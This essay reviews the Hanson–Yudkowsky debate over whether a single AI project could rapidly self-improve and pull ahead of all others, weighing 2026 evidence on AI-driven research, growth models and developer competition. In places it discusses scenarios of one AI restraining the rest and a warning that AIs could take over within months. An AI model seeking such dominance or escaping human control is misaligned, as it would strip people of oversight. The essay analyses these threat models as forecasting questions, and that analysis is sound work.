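In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began reporting AI's share of the work in its AI research, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company's figure was about a quarter, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A month later, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. That figure covers the whole company, and an hour of an agent's time may not be worth an hour of a researcher's.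 Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention had become the bottleneck, since even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

Measures of output are just as hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise since 2024 in the code each Anthropic engineer adds per day, but in surveys, technical workers estimate that AI makes them 1.4 to 4 times as productive. On research tasks, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they often fail at complex debugging.

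Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score built from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each one-point gain in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents arrived, and that this figure is rising.

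On these figures, AI contributes substantially to its own improvement but doesn't yet sustain it. This meets Hanson's condition as he worded it, so concepts drawn from AI now deserve more weight than he gave them in 2013. Researchers can use these concepts together with growth economics, as Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues did when they added what they had learned about AI to equations from growth economics.

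People who follow this evidence closely still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who had led the work behind Epoch AI's chess estimate, gave a 10–20% chance that software alone sets off an explosion within three years. Erdil doubted whether the loop could run through many orders of magnitude before fizzling out, and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50% and thought AI research would probably be fully automated in 2027. Neither forecast required the explosion to stay inside one project, so these odds are not directly comparable with the under 1% chance Hanson gave in 2008 to a sudden takeover by a single AI.

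## Would one project pull ahead of all the others?

A high r could mean that one company is pulling far ahead or that a whole industry is speeding up together. Hanson expected the whole industry to speed up. He gave his reasons in a July 2011 Overcoming Bias post, *Debating Yudkowsky*, and took them for granted in his 2013 post.

Hanson thought the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking were. Architecture is the general design of a mind, as distinct from its content, which is the particular things it knows and can do. A chunky insight comes in one large piece, so one team could find it alone.

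Hanson then described what foom would require. One team would have to find a powerful insight and build an AI around it. The AI would have to search for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, rebuild itself, and repeat the process. Eventually it would have to learn so well that within a few weeks it went from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world. Hanson did not count fast hardware or self-modifiable code as advantages, because every team's AI would have them. That is a good reply to the argument he had written out on Yudkowsky's behalf in 2008, which relied on a machine's ability to change its own code and hardware.

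### Architecture and content

Hanson had five reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and intelligence covers so many tasks that an insight improving all of them would be very unusual. He thought the first humans had mainly gained a better way of spreading innovations. Older AI researchers usually said that new architectures rearrange old ones. Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, the AI program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected, and concluded from it that AIs learn slowly because they know too little. Finally, most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

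A research literature supports the first of these reasons, and the last has held up well since 2011. Lenat and other veterans offer weaker evidence, since they can report only that they haven't found a powerful architecture themselves.

Hanson's 2008 example of Douglas Engelbart's team illustrates his point. The mouse and hypertext were about as big as insights get, but other companies made many of the small improvements that turned them into products, so the team didn't keep most of the gain. The comparison is weaker for an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself, because the copies might make the small improvements that Engelbart needed outsiders for.

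The board game Arimaa, designed to be hard for computers, provides a rough measure of how much single insights contribute to a program's progress. A commenter on Overcoming Bias cited a paper about the program that beat the human champion. The program's rating had risen by about 400 points in a year. Two changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. No single change produced most of the gain, though the two largest together account for about 40% of it.

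Yudkowsky's best argument at Jane Street was that human and chimpanzee brains are similar, yet humans dominate chimpanzees completely, which suggests that a modest change in architecture can have a large effect. Hanson replied that the main human advantage was culture, which language made easier to pass on and which free hands and wider ranges made more useful. He thought culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support and then grows rapidly, so a big difference between the brains isn't needed to explain human dominance.

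Hanson's account explains the human lead without assuming a powerful architecture, but it doesn't rule out foom. In his account, a small difference took one species over a threshold, and the other never caught up. If AI research has a similar threshold, the first project to cross it might also pull ahead of the others.

Hanson had a better answer about IQ. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that some general feature of brains matters a lot. Hanson suggested other causes, including differences in brain chemistry and the tendency of able people to have children together. He saw little reason to think people with high IQs have a different brain architecture.

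### China and the chimpanzees

In section 3.9 of his 2013 report, Yudkowsky asked why the most advanced country doesn't keep moving further ahead, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees, by contrast, fell behind because the genetic improvements in our ancestors never reached them.

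So would rival AI projects be more like China or more like chimpanzees? Yudkowsky sketched two extremes:

| | Extremely local | Extremely distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | A small number | A very large number |
| AI designs | Too different to exchange skills or improvements | Similar enough to trade both freely |
| Discoveries | Mostly secret | Mostly sold, since many buyers pay more than private use is worth |
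| Source of improvement | Each AI's work on itself | The whole economy of AIs, and published research |
| Very large AIs | Stay unified | Split into parts with their own goals |
| Projects that fall behind | Lose more ground | Catch up on cheap knowledge |
| Result | One AI can restrain all the others | Much trade and no global coordination |

Yudkowsky pointed out that the real outcome could mix the columns. But he thought that very high returns on cognitive reinvestment would produce a single winner whatever the other rows looked like. His deliberately absurd example was a trick that gives its finder superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology in five seconds. The runner-up is very unlikely to find the same trick in those five seconds, and the finder has no reason to sell it.

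The idea-production equation gives less extreme cases. Suppose that two projects follow the same path, one seven days behind the other, and that each improves only through its own work. Suppose also that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. With r = 3, the leader's software is about 2.8 times as good as its rival's a week before the leader's series would theoretically end, and about 23 times as good a day before. With r = 1.07, the leader's software is only about 40% better after a year.

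Yudkowsky is therefore right that high enough returns can turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. But Hanson would reject the assumption that each project improves only through its own work, since projects can also copy each other. Although copying is too slow to matter in a five-second takeoff, it could easily eliminate a 40% lead in one that lasts a year.

Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, mainly because he expected high returns. He also thought AI designs were too varied for much sharing, but he partly conceded this point. Open-source chess programmers had copied each other's improvements, which sped up progress in computer chess. This example and Hanson's argument that designs converge as a technology matures moved him "significantly" towards finding the distributed scenario "not completely unthinkable".

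Even the distributed scenario might leave people behind. An AI could copy another AI's new algorithm, but people couldn't install it in their brains, so Yudkowsky compared them to a poor country closed to foreign investment.

The economist Bryan Caplan sided with Hanson on Econlib (2013), saying that if superintelligence came, it would come gradually and in a decentralised way. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. He argued that very clever people don't make themselves cleverer and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. Commenters replied that people can't rewrite their brains as programmers rewrite software, and that a process can level off far above human ability. Both replies are sound, but neither addresses his point about decentralisation.

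### Could one team out-innovate the world?

In a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson responded to *Superintelligence*, a new book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hanson defined intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. Brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules, so a system that is much better at nearly everything needs better versions of thousands of modules. He couldn't see how a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets would produce them all.

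Hanson didn't think feedback was enough to let one project pull ahead of the others. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but if that is nearly as true outside the project as inside it, the project gains little on the rest of the world. It could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would lose the money from selling them.

Hanson expected superintelligence to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places, as industry did. He compared the idea of one project pulling ahead to the mistake somebody in the year 1000 might make on hearing that "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town with it. Hanson made an exception for brain emulations, because one that almost works is of little use, so the last step could bring a sudden gain.

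Yudkowsky's report had already given a partial answer by arguing that the world is a weaker competitor than its size suggests. Most people aren't scientists, most scientists don't work on AI, and those who do have to share ideas through slow speech and writing. His example was a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky later noted that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the example much weaker.

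The argument is good evidence that AIs could out-innovate human researchers, who can't copy skills from one person to another. But Hanson had asked how one project could outgrow the whole world. The rest of the world would have AIs too, and a rival with similar AIs could copy skills just as easily.

Hanson restated his case in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he compared the local scenario to the plot of a super-villain comic. Muehlhauser reproduced a paragraph in which Hanson gave fifteen arguments against that scenario. Some were new, such as the arguments that research is not vastly underfunded and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites don't support his claims nearly as strongly as he states them, and Muehlhauser agreed.

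### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had used two neural networks and learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, learned only by playing against itself, and reached a superhuman level in three days.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program's success as evidence for his side. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and the program played better without any of it. DeepMind had also pulled ahead without buying components from a large market of specialised firms. Go programs had gone from having no chance against professionals to far surpassing them in two years, without needing to improve themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

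Hanson replied that computer scientists had long used simple, general tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. A local foom would need an AI that beats the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy, and he expected such an AI to be a complicated combination of many tools. He said the best evidence would be how complex broad systems turn out to be.

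That was a fair test, and language models soon provided a result. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI had trained a simple, standard design, the transformer, with a great deal of computing power, and the models beat many specialised programs without extra training for each task.

Hanson had underestimated how much a simple architecture could do. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and Hanson had said in 2011 that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

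### Hanson's later forecasts

Hanson still expected slow progress after AlphaGo Zero. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that progress was unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for it to arrive without much warning. In a March 2023 podcast with Richard Hanania, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, he argued that firms are already superintelligences of a kind and improve only slowly. The comparison is limited because a firm can't copy its best employee or redesign that employee's brain.

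In a recap of his position from the same month, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson put the next jump in growth "in the next few centuries". He thought the transition would take roughly a decade, and that the economy might then double every few months or faster. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson thinks artificial life will eventually take over the Earth and probably won't be much like us.

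Hanson's estimate of a century now looks far too long. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI researchers, and especially superforecasters, had expected too little progress. Hanson's mistake about timing weakens the case for his method of extending past trends, but a technology can arrive early and still spread among many firms.

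### Whose predictions came true?

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor scored the predictions in the debate's ebook that events had since tested, asking whether a believer in Hanson's view or in Yudkowsky's would have been more surprised. Yudkowsky won on hand-coded knowledge and on ems. Hanson won on computing power and on the sharing of knowledge and design improvements between AIs. The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead, but said different weights could make them equal.

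Hanson's worst prediction was about Cyc, Lenat's project after Eurisko, in which staff entered millions of facts and rules by hand. In 2008 Hanson admired Cyc and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought most of it was bogus, and today's leading models don't need it. One commenter objected to giving Hanson any credit for foreseeing the importance of human writing to language models, because he had expected people to code the knowledge by hand. Hanson was right that content is important but wrong about how an AI would get it. This matters for foom because a project that can learn from existing text doesn't need decades to build its own store of knowledge, though its rivals can use much of the same text.

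Ems are still far off, while AI already does a good deal of skilled work. Yudkowsky expected AI to come first, but he deserves only a little credit for this, because Hanson leaned only slightly towards ems and both were very unsure when machine intelligence would arrive.

Yudkowsky was badly wrong about computing power. He had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. But the computing power used for the largest AI systems doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and most of the progress depended on it. One commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that scientists in 2008 would get further with today's research papers than with today's chips. That may be true, but researchers found many of the ideas in those papers by running experiments on better chips.

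Hanson's success here supports his main conclusion less than it seems to. If AI needs huge amounts of computing power, the cost rules out most companies as well as a team in a basement. That would leave a small number of leading projects, an outcome that belongs in the local column of Yudkowsky's table.

Commenters argued most about whether AI systems could share methods and learned skills. Yudkowsky had said that even two AIs with the same architecture would form concepts "effectively written in a different language". Designs did converge, as Hanson expected. Most of the field adopted the transformer, and a better transformer can help with speech and images as well as text. But some commenters pointed out that developers usually train a new model from scratch, and that merging two language models generally works only if they share much of their early training. Others replied that one model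 can learn from text that another has written. Methods have therefore spread much as Hanson expected, but learned skills are harder to transfer.

One commenter wrote that if people still disagree about whether a prediction came true after the facts are in, the prediction may have been closer to astrology than forecasting. This criticism is too harsh on the predictions about Cyc and computing power, where the results are clear. But it is fair for the question of whether AI needs a few big insights or many small ones, because one person can call the transformer a single decisive insight and another can point to the hundreds of refinements that made it useful.

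### The leading developers in late 2026

No developer had a clear lead among released models in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Astra was three points behind on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

The gap is wider between the small leading group and the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz took it for granted that the closed models of American firms have a large lead in ability.

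These facts fit a mixture of Yudkowsky's two extremes. The leading projects are few and keep many of their methods secret, as in the local scenario. But their designs are similar and they sell access to their models, as in the distributed one.

Hanson would predict a close race, but a close race doesn't yet count against Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's local scenario, the leader's ability rises sharply towards the end, after self-improvement has become self-sustaining, and AI has not reached that point. Public scores also cover only released models, so they would not show a lead that a developer kept to itself.

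Fast progress fits both views too, although people now often use "foom" for any fast takeoff, as the introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) does. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in November that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. That disaster would happen on a foom-like timescale, but it could involve AIs from several developers.

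The two views could be tested by tracking the gap between developers as AI takes over more of their research. If Hanson is right, followers should keep closing the gap by copying and buying what the leader has found, whereas it should widen if Yudkowsky is right. Measuring the gap only in months could hide the widening, because a follower that stays three months behind falls further behind in ability as progress speeds up.

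Hanson expects a firm to earn more by selling an innovation than by keeping it. It would therefore be strong evidence for Yudkowsky if a developer stopped selling its strongest model, used it only for its own research, and still pulled further ahead.
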